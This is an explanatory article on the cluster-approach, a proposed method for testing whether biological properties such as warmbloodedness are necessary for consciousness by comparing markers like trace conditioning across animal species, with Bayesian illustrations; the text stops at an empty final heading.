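# The cluster-approach to testing biological naturalism about consciousness

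## Biological naturalism and why evidence about it is hard to find

The cluster-approach is a proposed method for testing biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on some biological property and not on computation alone. It looks for evidence in animals. If a property such as warmbloodedness is necessary for consciousness, independent signs of consciousness should concentrate in the species that have it. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed the idea in 2025, and Christian de Weerd named it in a 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The method turns to animals because more obvious sources of evidence have yielded little.

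Consciousness here means subjective experience of any kind, however simple. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that for a conscious organism "there is something it is like to be that organism". Being a bat probably feels like something, while being a stone probably doesn't. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) starts from this definition in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* and distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do.

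Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever material performs them. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) illustrate the intuition with an AND gate, a device whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on. An AND gate built from water pipes processes the same information as one built from electrical circuits. If consciousness also depends only on the computation, a silicon chip could have it.

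Computational functionalism is a special case of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. But some functions are not computations. Seth gives the examples of digestion and the circulation of blood. A program can simulate digestion, but it doesn't break down any food. So someone can think that consciousness depends entirely on what brains do and still deny that a computer could be conscious by running a program.

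The philosopher John Searle first proposed biological naturalism in 1980. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, says that consciousness is a biological phenomenon like any other, caused by neurobiological processes and existing in the structures of the brain. He allowed that things other than brains could be conscious. He argued that the brain is itself a machine, and that people, who have already built artificial hearts, might one day build an artificial machine with the right causal powers. But he denied that a program could supply those powers merely by running.

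Seth uses the term "biological naturalism" differently, to mean that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. Elsewhere in the same article, he describes it as the view that biological properties are necessary for consciousness. These are different claims, though they sound alike. Seth notes on his website that the article drew fifty commentaries, and at least one is entirely about what the term should mean.

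### Three readings of the term

Read literally, Seth's first formulation restricts consciousness to living things. This is a more modest claim than biopsychism, the view that everything alive is conscious, including single cells, and Seth does not insist that life must be carbon-based. But to decide which systems could be conscious, we would first have to decide which are alive, and that is hardly easier. De Weerd adds that several of the properties biological naturalists care about, including metabolism, do not obviously require a system to be alive. The view is also hard to test on animals, because they are all alive and so provide no non-living cases for comparison.

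Bradford Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) formulates the biological requirement, the thesis that, under the actual laws of nature, having an experience requires having some biological state. This is a claim of nomic (or nomological) necessity, so it doesn't concern whether a conscious robot could exist in a universe with other laws. The thesis also leaves open what consciousness is. A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state can accept it, and so can a dualist who thinks pain is distinct from brain states but tied to them by the laws of nature.

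Saad's requirement is deliberately weaker than some alternatives, such as the thesis that every experience is identical with a biological state, or that every experience has a wholly biological basis. If consciousness requires both a certain functional organisation and living neurons to implement it, these stronger theses are false, or at least hard to defend, yet a digital computer still could not be conscious. A debate about the stronger theses can therefore end without settling whether a digital computer could be conscious, which is what people wanted to know.

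On another reading, biology matters instead of function. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) credits the philosopher Ned Block with framing the dispute as one between the biological realiser, or "meat", and the computational role it performs. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that such a view is untestable in its pure form. They imagine replacing a brain region crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information exactly as the tissue did. The patient behaves as before and still insists on being conscious. If biology matters in itself, the patient's experience may have changed or disappeared, but no experiment could reveal this, because every experiment on consciousness ultimately relies on what people report or do.

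Few biological naturalists seem to hold the view in that form. De Weerd finds that most of them think functions matter but, unlike computational functionalists, think only certain materials can support the relevant functions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise allows that biological naturalism can be a functionalist theory, since the causal powers in question might in principle exist in another material.

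From here on, "biological naturalism" means the family of views on which at least one biological property is necessary for consciousness under the actual laws of nature, and matters as more than a way of running a computation. This is slightly narrower than Saad's thesis, which also covers views on which computation is all that matters but only a living brain happens to be capable of the right computation. People who hold those views are also computational functionalists, and counting them on both sides would blur the dispute.

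Johannes Kleiner's commentary on terminology, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, gives a further reason for choosing this reading. Kleiner argues that many of the properties Seth discusses are only contingently unique to living things: organisms have them and most machines do not, but engineers could build them in. Some chips already run in continuous time, as neurons do, and engineers are already building robots with bodies and a degree of agency. Anyone who restricts consciousness to living things must either stand by one of these properties and attribute life to any machine that acquires it, or keep switching to properties that machines don't yet have.

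Claiming that some property of brains is necessary for consciousness avoids most of this problem. The property would be necessary whether or not a machine could have it, and a machine that did have it would meet one requirement for consciousness. The drawback is that "biological" becomes a looser term, covering properties that organisms have and conventional computers lack, but that future computers might have. Kleiner prefers to define biological naturalism as the denial that any single formal description captures what all conscious organisms have in common. That definition avoids the dilemma, but it doesn't give researchers a particular property to look for.

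### The candidate properties

A candidate property is a biological property that someone has proposed as necessary for consciousness. The proposals range in scale from the chemistry of a single cell to the temperature of a whole animal, and some of their proponents suggest them only tentatively.

- Autopoiesis, or self-production: a living cell continually regenerates its own components and maintains the boundary around them. Computers and factories produce other things. Seth gives this property a central place in his case.
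- Metabolism, the chemistry by which organisms turn food into energy and into their own substance. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for its importance in 2016.
- Warmbloodedness, or endothermy: keeping the body warm with heat from one's own metabolism, as mammals and birds do. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed it in 2023.
- Ephaptic coupling, the influence of neurons on one another through electric fields, without synapses. Hunt and Jones are its proponents.
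- Electrical oscillations that move rhythmically across cell membranes in living brains. This is a more recent suggestion from Godfrey-Smith, in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, an article of March 2026, where he doubts that artificial hardware could reproduce them.
- Electromagnetic fields from mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The biochemist Nick Lane suggests that these fields influence the firing of neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate them.
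- Electrochemical signalling between neurons, which Block has raised as a possibility.
- A biological style of computation, from Milinkovic and Aru. Digital computers have separable levels, so that a programmer can ignore the physics underneath. In brains, on this proposal, the levels do not separate, and the need for energy shapes the processing throughout.

Milinkovic and Aru say that a non-biological system might compute in the same style, so their candidate illustrates the looseness just mentioned. It is also close to computational functionalism, and whether it counts as a version of that view depends on how broadly one uses the word "computation".

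Biological naturalists disagree about more than which property matters. Seth links several of the candidates through predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects those guesses, and through the free energy principle, which extends the idea of minimising surprise to living systems in general. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks this way of developing it is probably mistaken. His counterexample is the male funnel-web spider, which spends almost all its life in a den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there minimises surprise, but females won't visit, so a male that never leaves has no offspring. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action is for getting things done, which sometimes means more surprise.

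The spider example is a decent argument against one theory of what organisms do, but it doesn't rule out any property on the list. Arguments in this field often have the same result.

### Why neither thought experiments nor AI systems settle the dispute

The best-known argument against biological naturalism comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to inputs exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness depended on neurons, it would have to fade out or vanish during the replacement while the person went on reporting it as usual, which Chalmers finds unacceptable.

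Biological naturalists mostly reject the set-up of the replacement thought experiment. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a classification of objections to AI consciousness, reports the philosopher Rosa Cao's reply that what the parts of a brain do depends on their material, so nobody could carry out the replacement. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Block objects that the argument begs the question, since someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would expect the experience to change. As de Weerd observes, the thought experiment mainly persuades people who already sympathised with its conclusion.

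Laboratory work on humans is limited in a different way, because every subject has living neurons. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, holds that information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" broadcasts it to many specialised systems in the brain. Experimenters test the theory by comparing brain activity when a person sees a target with brain activity when the same target goes unseen. The neurons are alive in both conditions, so the results fit equally well with the claim that broadcasting is enough for consciousness and the claim that the broadcasting has to happen in living tissue.

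An AI system looks like the missing comparison because it could have the computation without the biology, but it is hard to find out whether such a system is conscious. With animals, researchers rely on markers, which are observable capacities or behaviours that raise the probability that an animal is conscious without proving it. In *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI*, a 2023 interview in Undark, Birch calls this inference entirely reasonable for animals that evolved as humans did and have similar nervous systems. The inference is less reliable for a system with access to trillions of words of training data and the goal of mimicking human behaviour. People write a great deal about pain, fear and sunsets, so a model that has learned to imitate their writing can produce convincing reports of experience whether or not it has any. Birch calls this the gaming problem.

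In terms of probability, the strength of a piece of evidence E for the hypothesis C that a system is conscious is a ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The numerator is the probability of observing E if the system is conscious, and the denominator is the probability of observing it if the system is not. Suppose, for illustration, that a behaviour is ten times more likely in a conscious animal than in an unconscious one. Observing it then multiplies the odds that the animal is conscious by ten. In a language model, training may make the same behaviour almost certain whether or not the model is conscious. The ratio is then close to one, so observing the behaviour leaves the odds almost unchanged and gives no reason to think that the model lacks consciousness.

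Many researchers have therefore turned from studying how AI systems behave to looking inside them for the kinds of organisation that theories of consciousness describe. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this in an influential 2023 review, and acknowledged that their conclusions depend on assuming computational functionalism. Biological naturalists reject that assumption, so these conclusions cannot settle their dispute with functionalists. This difficulty is called the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces.

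Suppose researchers find a genuine global workspace in a language model. A computational functionalist who accepts global workspace theory will conclude that the model is conscious. A biological naturalist will conclude that the theory is wrong or incomplete, since they hold that the model is not conscious despite its workspace. Both are reasoning correctly from the finding and what they already believed, and both could have expected that a workspace can exist in silicon.

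The biological naturalist can then suggest that consciousness requires a workspace plus something else, such as metabolism. The philosopher Tom McClelland, whose case for agnosticism de Weerd discusses at length, replies that this only adds another hypothesis to those we cannot tell apart using the evidence. He thinks nobody can say whether a workspace and consciousness would occur together in a machine without explaining why they occur together in living creatures.

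AI research can refute some claims in this area, such as the claim that only living tissue could perform a certain function, by producing a computer that performs it. But conventional AI systems would be a poor sample for testing biological naturalism even if the gaming and Janus problems were solved, because they lack nearly all the candidate properties at once. If a perfectly reliable test found no consciousness in any of them, we still wouldn't know which missing property was responsible, or whether the reason was instead the computations they perform.

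Animals differ from one another in some of these properties, and none of them learned their behavior from human writing. Birch argued in 2025 that the dispute looks stuck because biological naturalists have not yet worked out what their hypotheses predict. He wrote that "the research program of trying to winnow down the list has barely begun", and proposed starting with animals and testing one candidate property at a time by comparing species that have it with species that lack it.

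## How the cluster-approach works

Biologists can't directly observe whether an animal is conscious, so they have to compare species using markers of consciousness. If Humphrey is right about warmbloodedness, for instance, these markers should be fairly common among mammals and birds and rare among lizards, fish, insects and octopuses. Biologists can check this without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness, but they do have to agree on the markers.

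In general terms, with X for a candidate property and M for a set of markers, the argument goes like this:

1. X is necessary for consciousness, so no animal without X is conscious.
2. The markers M are reliable. Conscious animals often show many of them, and unconscious animals seldom do.
3. The markers are independent of X. The reasons for trusting them do not assume that X matters, and X does not bring them about in some way that has nothing to do with consciousness.
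4. Therefore M should concentrate in species with X, and species without X should seldom show many of the markers.

If animals without X are never conscious (necessity) and unconscious animals seldom show many markers (reliability), then animals without X seldom show many markers. The other half of the conclusion, that the markers concentrate in species with X, also requires some of those species to be conscious. That is a safe assumption, because humans are conscious and have the properties that biological naturalists propose.

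Independence matters when researchers reason in the opposite direction, from what they find in animals to whether X is necessary for consciousness. Suppose someone counted shivering as a marker. Mammals and birds shiver to keep warm, so they would outscore lizards whether or not consciousness has anything to do with body heat, and their higher scores would not be evidence that it does. More plausible markers can have the same fault. For example, a warm brain may work faster, and an animal with a faster brain may learn better, whether or not it is conscious.

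The comparison also needs some animals to lack X, and de Weerd points out that no animal lacks a metabolism.

### Where the proposal and its name came from

The idea grew out of Birch's work on animals. In a 2022 article on invertebrates, he suggested looking for clusters of cognitive abilities that conscious perception seems to make possible in people. A year later he and the philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in the magazine Aeon that anyone wanting to understand sentience in AI should first understand it in animals. Brown, Paul and Birch gave cognitive scientists similar advice in a two-page article, *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024).

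Birch applied this thinking to biological naturalism in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, an essay he posted in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. Most of the essay concerns other problems. Birch expects millions of people to mistakenly attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots, and he thinks AI systems might have a very alien form of consciousness that nobody yet knows how to detect. He compares species in a few pages near the end, where he is looking for a way out of the Janus problem. He writes that making progress this way "just requires a lot of work".

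De Weerd's name for the method refers to its 2025 version. Birch wants biological naturalists to commit to predictions. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* likewise argues that they must make some, or the dispute will become unsolvable.

*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply published in the same month as the essay, casts doubt on the whole programme. Birch mentions biological theories that evidence has already refuted or could refute, and hopes that testing will gradually shorten the list. The reply objects that there are practically unlimited possible biological theories, so refuting them one at a time won't shorten the list unless researchers also have a systematic way of choosing which to test.

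This seems right about possible theories, but people have argued for far fewer of them. For now, a published argument serves as a rough criterion for choosing among the possible theories. It is not a very good one, because when one candidate property is ruled out, a biological naturalist can publish an argument for another, and the cluster-approach by itself gives no reason to expect that to stop. But we can still learn something from each test about the property it concerns.

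### Strict and graded predictions

De Weerd sets a strict standard for how rare markers should be in animals without X. His example uses three capacities, which are learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time (trace conditioning), connecting information from different senses (cross-modal learning), and quickly changing a learned response when the rewards are swapped (rapid reversal learning). If these are reliable markers and warmbloodedness is necessary for consciousness, he writes, no animal should show them without being warm-blooded.

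De Weerd attributes this prediction to Birch, but Birch's own version is graded. He allows for isolated markers in animals without X, but if X is necessary, those animals should not show a strong concentration of markers. A fish without X that passed a trace conditioning test and failed every other test would contradict de Weerd's version but not Birch's.

The strict prediction follows only if no unconscious animal ever shows a marker. Nobody who works with markers believes they are infallible. An animal might have evolved an unconscious way to pass a particular test, or the experimenters might have misread its behavior.

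Suppose, as an invented example, that warmbloodedness is necessary for consciousness and that researchers test thirty cold-blooded species for five markers each. Suppose also that an unconscious species has a one-in-ten chance of showing any given marker, independently of the other results. The researchers should then expect about fifteen false positives in their 150 tests. The chance of getting none is 0.9^150, or roughly one in seven million, so the strict prediction would almost certainly fail even though the hypothesis was true.

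For the graded prediction, a strong concentration can mean at least four of the five markers. The chance that any of the thirty species has four or more is about 1.4 percent. If several did, something would be wrong with the assumptions, and the necessity of warmbloodedness would be an obvious assumption to question.

That small figure depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If a good memory were enough to pass all five tests, an unconscious species with a good memory would show all five markers, and finding them together would provide only one piece of evidence. A set of markers is more useful when no single ordinary ability could produce them all.

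Political scientists have had the same difficulty with fallible measurements. To study which conditions are necessary for an outcome, such as a revolution, they sometimes list every combination of conditions and outcomes in a table and check which combinations occur. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, an article on this technique, warns that measurement errors can change the results dramatically. A rule that allows no exceptions is especially vulnerable to such errors, because one misclassified case is enough to make it appear false.

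A drawback of the graded prediction is that someone has to decide how many markers make a strong concentration. Three or four out of five would both be reasonable. Researchers need to choose the number before they see the results, since otherwise a defender of X can raise the requirement each time another animal meets it.

### What counts against necessity

Sorting species by whether they have X and how many markers they show gives four combinations.

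| | Many markers | Few markers |
|---|---|---|
| Species has X | Fits the claim that X is necessary, but fits its denial equally well | Compatible with the claim, since X may be necessary without being enough |
| Species lacks X | Counts against the claim | What the claim predicts |

Only a species that lacks X and shows many markers counts against the claim that X is necessary for consciousness. A species that has X and shows few markers is consistent with the claim, just as a room full of air that is not on fire is consistent with fire needing oxygen. For example, a warm-blooded animal with hardly any markers might lack something else that consciousness requires, or it might be conscious and bad at learning.

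A species counts as having "few markers" only if researchers have tested it and it did poorly. Researchers haven't tested the great majority of species for any of these capacities, so those species don't belong in the table.

The claim that X is necessary is therefore different from the claim that X and the markers are correlated, although the language of clusters can make them sound alike. *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter on methods for comparing cases, explains the difference with an example from the political scientist Gary Goertz. One hypothesis is that the more economically developed a country is, the more likely it is to be a democracy. Another is that a country needs some minimum of economic development to be a democracy at all. A rich dictatorship counts against the first hypothesis but not the second, which could be refuted only by a democracy below the minimum.

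A correlation coefficient doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of exception, so it can obscure the one that matters. Here are two imaginary surveys of forty species each.

| | Has X, many markers | Has X, few markers | Lacks X, many markers | Lacks X, few markers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.58 |
| Survey B | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.58 |

The correlation between having X and showing many markers is exactly the same in both surveys, but survey A contains no species that counts against X being necessary, while survey B contains ten. Reporting only the correlation would leave out this difference, which is what we most wanted to know.

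The most informative species to study are those that lack the biological feature being tested but whose behavior suggests they are likely to have many of the markers. Studying another clever monkey would provide almost no evidence about whether warmbloodedness is necessary for consciousness, because we would be about equally likely to find one either way.

Goertz's minimum is also a useful model for properties that come in degrees. If animals have more or less of X, the claim must be that consciousness requires at least a certain amount of it, and an animal that has less than that amount but many markers counts against the claim. This amount, like the number of markers, has to be fixed in advance, because a claim that consciousness requires "enough" of some property can fit any result.

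### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one such animal should matter. The numbers that follow are invented.

Let N be the hypothesis that X is necessary for consciousness, and suppose its prior probability is 0.2. Let E be the discovery of a strong cluster of markers in an animal without X. If N is true, the animal is unconscious despite showing the markers, so E is unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.05. If N is false, the animal may well be conscious, and E has a probability of 0.5. This probability isn't higher because many animals without X might be unconscious for other reasons, or conscious without showing many markers.

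The probability of N after the discovery is

P(N | E) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.01 / 0.41 ≈ 0.024

The probability of the hypothesis has fallen from one in five to about one in forty. A second animal of the same kind, if it is independent of the first, reduces it to about one in 400. Each animal divides the odds on N by ten, because E is ten times less likely if X is necessary than if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 4 and become 1 to 40, then 1 to 400.

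The second animal has to come from a separate lineage, because two closely related species may have inherited the same capacities from a common ancestor. In that case, the second species adds very little evidence to the first.

The strict prediction would set the probability of E if X is necessary at zero instead of 0.05. One animal would then reduce the probability of N to zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Fallible markers cannot justify that certainty. Even 0.05 may be too low. The figure might be 0.25, for example, if one ordinary ability can produce several markers at once, and a single animal would then lower the probability of N only from 0.2 to about 0.11.

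Evidence in favour of necessity accumulates more slowly. Suppose researchers test an animal without X and find no strong cluster. That result has a probability of 0.95 if X is necessary and 0.5 if it is not, so it nearly doubles the odds of N, raising its probability from 0.2 to about 0.32. On these numbers, it takes nearly four such animals to offset one that lacks X but shows a strong cluster. Species that lack both X and the markers are also often close relatives, so a long list of them may contain few independent results.

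### Blaming the markers

If researchers found a cold-blooded animal with a strong cluster, the prediction would fail. But it relied on two assumptions, that warmbloodedness is necessary and that the markers are reliable, so its failure would show only that something in the combination is wrong. Humphrey could accept every experimental result and conclude that the markers do not indicate consciousness. He could also say that this animal was a rare false positive, or argue that the experimenters had overlooked a simpler explanation of its behaviour.

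It can be reasonable to doubt the markers. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* gives the example of a law-abiding friend who turns out to own the gun that police say was used in a crime. This is some evidence that the friend did it, but also some evidence that the police have the wrong weapon. Similarly, a strong cluster in an octopus can make it more likely that octopuses are conscious while also weakening the case for the markers. The size of each effect depends on what one believed before.

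The earlier calculation assumed that the markers are reliable. Here we give that a probability of 0.8, and assume that if they are unreliable, half of all animals without X will show a strong cluster whether or not X is necessary. The table shows how the same discoveries change two people's probabilities that X is necessary. The sceptic starts at 0.2 and the believer at 0.9.

| | Before | After one animal | After two | After very many |
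|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: X is necessary | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sceptic: markers are reliable | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Believer: X is necessary | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Believer: markers are reliable | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The sceptic mostly gives up the idea that X is necessary and keeps the markers, while the believer mostly gives up the markers. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, and they agreed at the start about how much to trust the markers.

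The last column is more troubling for the method. After two animals the probabilities hardly change, however many more the researchers find. If the markers are unreliable, we should expect to find clusters in animals without X, so finding more of them does nothing to rule out unreliability. The sceptic's probability for necessity never falls below about 0.05. The simpler calculation could reach 0.0025 only because it assumed that the markers were reliable. A believer who started out nearly certain of their reliability would have revised their probability for necessity much more.

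More similar clusters therefore won't bring these two into agreement. Evidence about the markers themselves might, if it comes from a source other than the disputed animals. Experiments on people are the obvious source, since people can report what they experienced.

Rejecting the markers also means giving up evidence of consciousness in other animals. Someone who rejects trace conditioning as a marker because an octopus is capable of it can't go on citing it as evidence that rats are conscious. They could say that it is a good marker only in warm-blooded animals, but they would need a separate reason for drawing the line there. Without one, they are assuming that warm-bloodedness matters, which is the hypothesis being tested.

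Researchers can make this move harder by getting both sides to agree on the markers before anyone looks at the results. That may be difficult. De Weerd notes that some prominent biological naturalists, including Humphrey, already prefer different markers from those computational functionalists tend to use.

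## Which cognitive capacities count as markers, and why

Researchers look for markers by experimenting on people. Suppose people can learn a certain kind of thing about a sound they consciously heard, but not about a sound their brain registered without their noticing. That kind of learning is then some evidence of conscious hearing, and an animal capable of it might be conscious too. The argument depends on whether the human result is correct and whether consciousness plays a similar role in other species, and researchers dispute both.

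### The facilitation hypothesis

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (online 2020, print 2022), Birch looks for a middle way between two methods that he thinks fail. One is to take a complete theory of human consciousness and apply it to animals. Global workspace theory, for example, has good evidence in humans, but the human workspace supplies information for speech, planning, reasoning and much else. The theory gives no way to decide how many of these capacities an animal can lack and still be conscious.

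The other method is to count similarities between animals and people without relying on a theory. But a nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus, and so can a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain. Anyone who counts learned avoidance as a sign of consciousness needs a reason to discount such cases, and any good reason will rely on some theory.

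Birch therefore makes one modest assumption, which he calls the facilitation hypothesis. He proposes that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to exercise a cluster of cognitive abilities on that stimulus, provided that the stimulus, the difficulty of the task and everything else stay the same. Experimenters have found this condition very hard to meet.

Most theories of consciousness are compatible with the hypothesis, but it excludes some views. The hypothesis is false if conscious perception makes no difference to cognition or only helps people tell others what they have seen. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, adds that some philosophers think consciousness is a by-product of evolution with little use, and others think unconscious perception does not exist. The hypothesis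 would be surprising if the first group is right, and there would be no unconscious perception to compare conscious perception with if the second is.

Consciousness can facilitate an ability without being necessary for it. An animal might manage one of these tasks unconsciously, only more slowly, so Birch wants evidence of several abilities together. He compares them to symptoms, which make a diagnosis more likely as they accumulate. His three candidates are the capacities from de Weerd's example, and a typical case of each follows.

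- Trace conditioning: a tone sounds and stops, a second later a puff of air hits the eye, and after enough repetitions the learner blinks just before the puff.
- Rapid reversal learning: food is always under the blue lid and never under the yellow one, until one day it is the other way round and the learner soon switches lids.
- Cross-modal learning: the learner discovers that a certain smell goes with a certain sound.

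### Trace conditioning

The best-known evidence comes from Robert Clark and Larry Squire, who began publishing their experiments on human blinking in 1998. Volunteers watched a silent film while two sounds played, only one of which signalled a puff of air to the eye. In trace conditioning, that sound stopped before the puff arrived, while in delay conditioning it was still playing. Clark and Squire measured how much more often people blinked at the predictive sound than at the other, and afterwards asked them what they had noticed about the order of events.

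Clark reports in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* that, of 14 people given 120 trials of the trace version, only the seven who had worked out the relationship learned to blink at the right sound. In the delay version, the three unaware people learned as well as the seven aware ones. Patients with amnesia, four in each version, learned in the delay version but not in the trace version, which suggests that trace conditioning relies on the kind of memory that people can put into words.

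These results were correlations, so Clark and Squire tried to control awareness directly. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), they gave some volunteers a demanding second task to keep them from noticing the pattern, and told others about the pattern in advance. Distraction abolished trace conditioning but left delay conditioning intact (nine people in each distracted group). Eight people who knew the pattern and had no second task learned the trace version well.

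A later experiment used the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. After several puffs in a row, people thought another puff was less likely. In the delay version they still blinked more, as if repetition had strengthened a reflex regardless of what they expected. In the trace version they blinked less, in line with their expectations. This is probably the most impressive result of the series, because the same sequence of events had opposite effects on the two kinds of learning.

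The groups were small, though. In another of these studies, awareness scores correlated with blinking at 0.49 among twenty people doing trace conditioning and at −0.13 among twenty doing delay conditioning. With twenty people, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.77.

Other laboratories have confirmed the link between awareness and trace conditioning more often than the contrast with delay conditioning. In *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans* (2001), Knuttinen, Power and colleagues tested two delay and two trace schedules and found that awareness was associated with learning in both kinds. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), Lovibond and colleagues followed Clark and Squire's procedure in two experiments. Only people who knew which sound predicted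 the puff learned to respond differently to the two sounds, whether or not there was a gap between sound and puff.

Birch replies that this is no threat to trace conditioning as a marker, since consciousness could help with both kinds of learning. That is true, but the contrast between them helped support the case for trace conditioning. If people need awareness even for simple delay conditioning, then either many very simple animals are conscious, or the human result doesn't carry over to other species. Anyone who says the result for delay conditioning doesn't carry over will have trouble explaining why the result for trace conditioning does.

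Another problem is that the facilitation hypothesis concerns consciously perceiving a stimulus, while these experiments tested whether volunteers also knew a rule about it. The "unaware" volunteers presumably heard the sounds but missed the relationship between a sound and the puff. An animal could likewise have a rich experience of a tone without consciously knowing that it predicts anything.

Clark and Squire's successful learners timed their blinks to the gap between the two stimuli. Birch calls this full trace conditioning. In partial trace conditioning, a learner connects two separated events without learning the interval between them. The human evidence supports only the full version, so an animal that learns only to expect food some time after a smell has not yet shown the marker.

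### Rapid reversal learning

The main evidence on reversal involves stimuli that people could not see. Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, asked volunteers to press a button on the side where a target appeared. An arrow appeared before each target. For half the experiment it stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds and was easy to see. For the other half it lasted 33 milliseconds, and a pattern then covered it so that people didn't notice it. The arrow pointed to the target's side 75 percent of the time in one block of 100 trials and only 25 percent in another. Nobody told the volunteers when the blocks changed.

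People relied on the visible arrows in the block where the arrows were mostly right and stopped relying on them in the block where they were mostly wrong. The hidden arrows also influenced people, who responded about nine milliseconds faster when an arrow pointed the right way, but this effect didn't change between blocks. In a check at the end, people could tell the direction of the visible arrows 98 percent of the time and of the hidden arrows 50 percent of the time, which is what guessing would produce. The analysis used 26 people.

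The evidence for learning from visible arrows is much stronger than the evidence against learning from hidden ones. The visible-arrow results were about 52 times more likely if people had adapted between blocks than if they hadn't. The hidden-arrow results were only 3.3 times more likely if people had not adapted than if they had. Calling this reversal learning is also a little generous, because on average the volunteers learned to disregard misleading arrows but did not become faster when the target appeared on the opposite side.

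In a second experiment, the volunteers moved their eyes to the target. The arrows pointed the right way 50, 69 or 88 percent of the time, in blocks of fewer than forty trials. Fourteen people who saw the arrows adjusted to their reliability, but fourteen who didn't see them did not adjust.

A more recent study, *Extracting probability in the absence of visual awareness* (Hung, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite. The researchers hid a dot between two displays of random letters, then showed a tilted pattern on the left or right. For ten people, the dot and the pattern appeared on the same side in all 160 training trials, while for another ten, the dot's side did not predict the pattern's. Both groups then took the same test, in which the dot and the pattern appeared on the same side 75 percent of the time. People trained on the reliable dot responded about 18 milliseconds faster when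 the pattern appeared on the dot's side, while the other group responded about 17 milliseconds faster when it appeared on the opposite side.

People had apparently learned a probability from dots they couldn't locate. The direction of the second effect is odd, since useless training should have left people with no preference. A follow-up with twenty people suggested that they were attending to whichever side was less likely. The groups were small, and people in one of them located the hidden dot slightly better than chance. Still, the result makes it harder to say that adapting to changed probabilities requires consciousness. Consciousness may still make adapting faster, which is all that the facilitation hypothesis requires.

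### Cross-modal learning

Cross-modal learning has the weakest human evidence of the three. Birch relies on a 2012 experiment by Palmer and Ramsey that used the McGurk effect, in which the sight of a speaker's lips changes the syllable people hear. Palmer and Ramsey kept the lips out of awareness with flash suppression, where bright, changing images shown to one eye stop people from seeing what is in front of the other, and the effect vanished. But the McGurk effect is a change in perception that requires no learning during the experiment, so the result doesn't directly show that consciousness helps people learn new connections between senses.

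Scott and colleagues tested learning more directly in 2018 and reported that people can associate a sound with an image when they perceive both unconsciously. Birch is not convinced that people perceived the sounds unconsciously. The sounds were spoken names, and the experimenters excluded anyone who reported hearing a name, but a person might hear a faint noise without recognising it as a name. He calls the evidence inconclusive. He adds that Scott's result, even if correct, would not refute him, because he claims only that cross-modal learning is substantially easier with consciously perceived stimuli. But if the difference is only one of ease, finding the ability in an animal is weaker evidence that the animal is conscious. Researchers would need to know how quickly and reliably the animal learned, and how quickly an unconscious animal would have learned the same thing.

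### Switching the abilities off together

If a species shows all three abilities, Birch expects critics to say that it might do so unconsciously, even if people do it consciously. He proposes a further experiment using procedures that keep a stimulus out of awareness in people, such as showing a pattern immediately after an image, flash suppression and distracting tasks. He calls them all "masking" for short.

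1. Find a masking procedure that stops the animal from exercising one of the abilities, such as trace conditioning.
2. See whether the same procedure also stops the other abilities in the cluster.
3. Check that simpler learning, such as delay conditioning, continues as before.

An animal can't report whether a mask removed a stimulus from its experience, so Birch would infer this from the pattern of results. If one masking procedure disables the whole cluster of abilities but leaves simpler learning intact, this is evidence both that the mask worked and that the abilities depend on consciousness in that animal.

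The last part of Birch's proposal is to compare species to see whether lineages that have evolved trace conditioning usually have the other two abilities as well. The cluster-approach uses the same comparison but adds a biological property. In 2020, Birch thought nobody yet had the data on masking in animals such as bees, or on how closely the abilities go together across species.

### Michel's objection from signal strength

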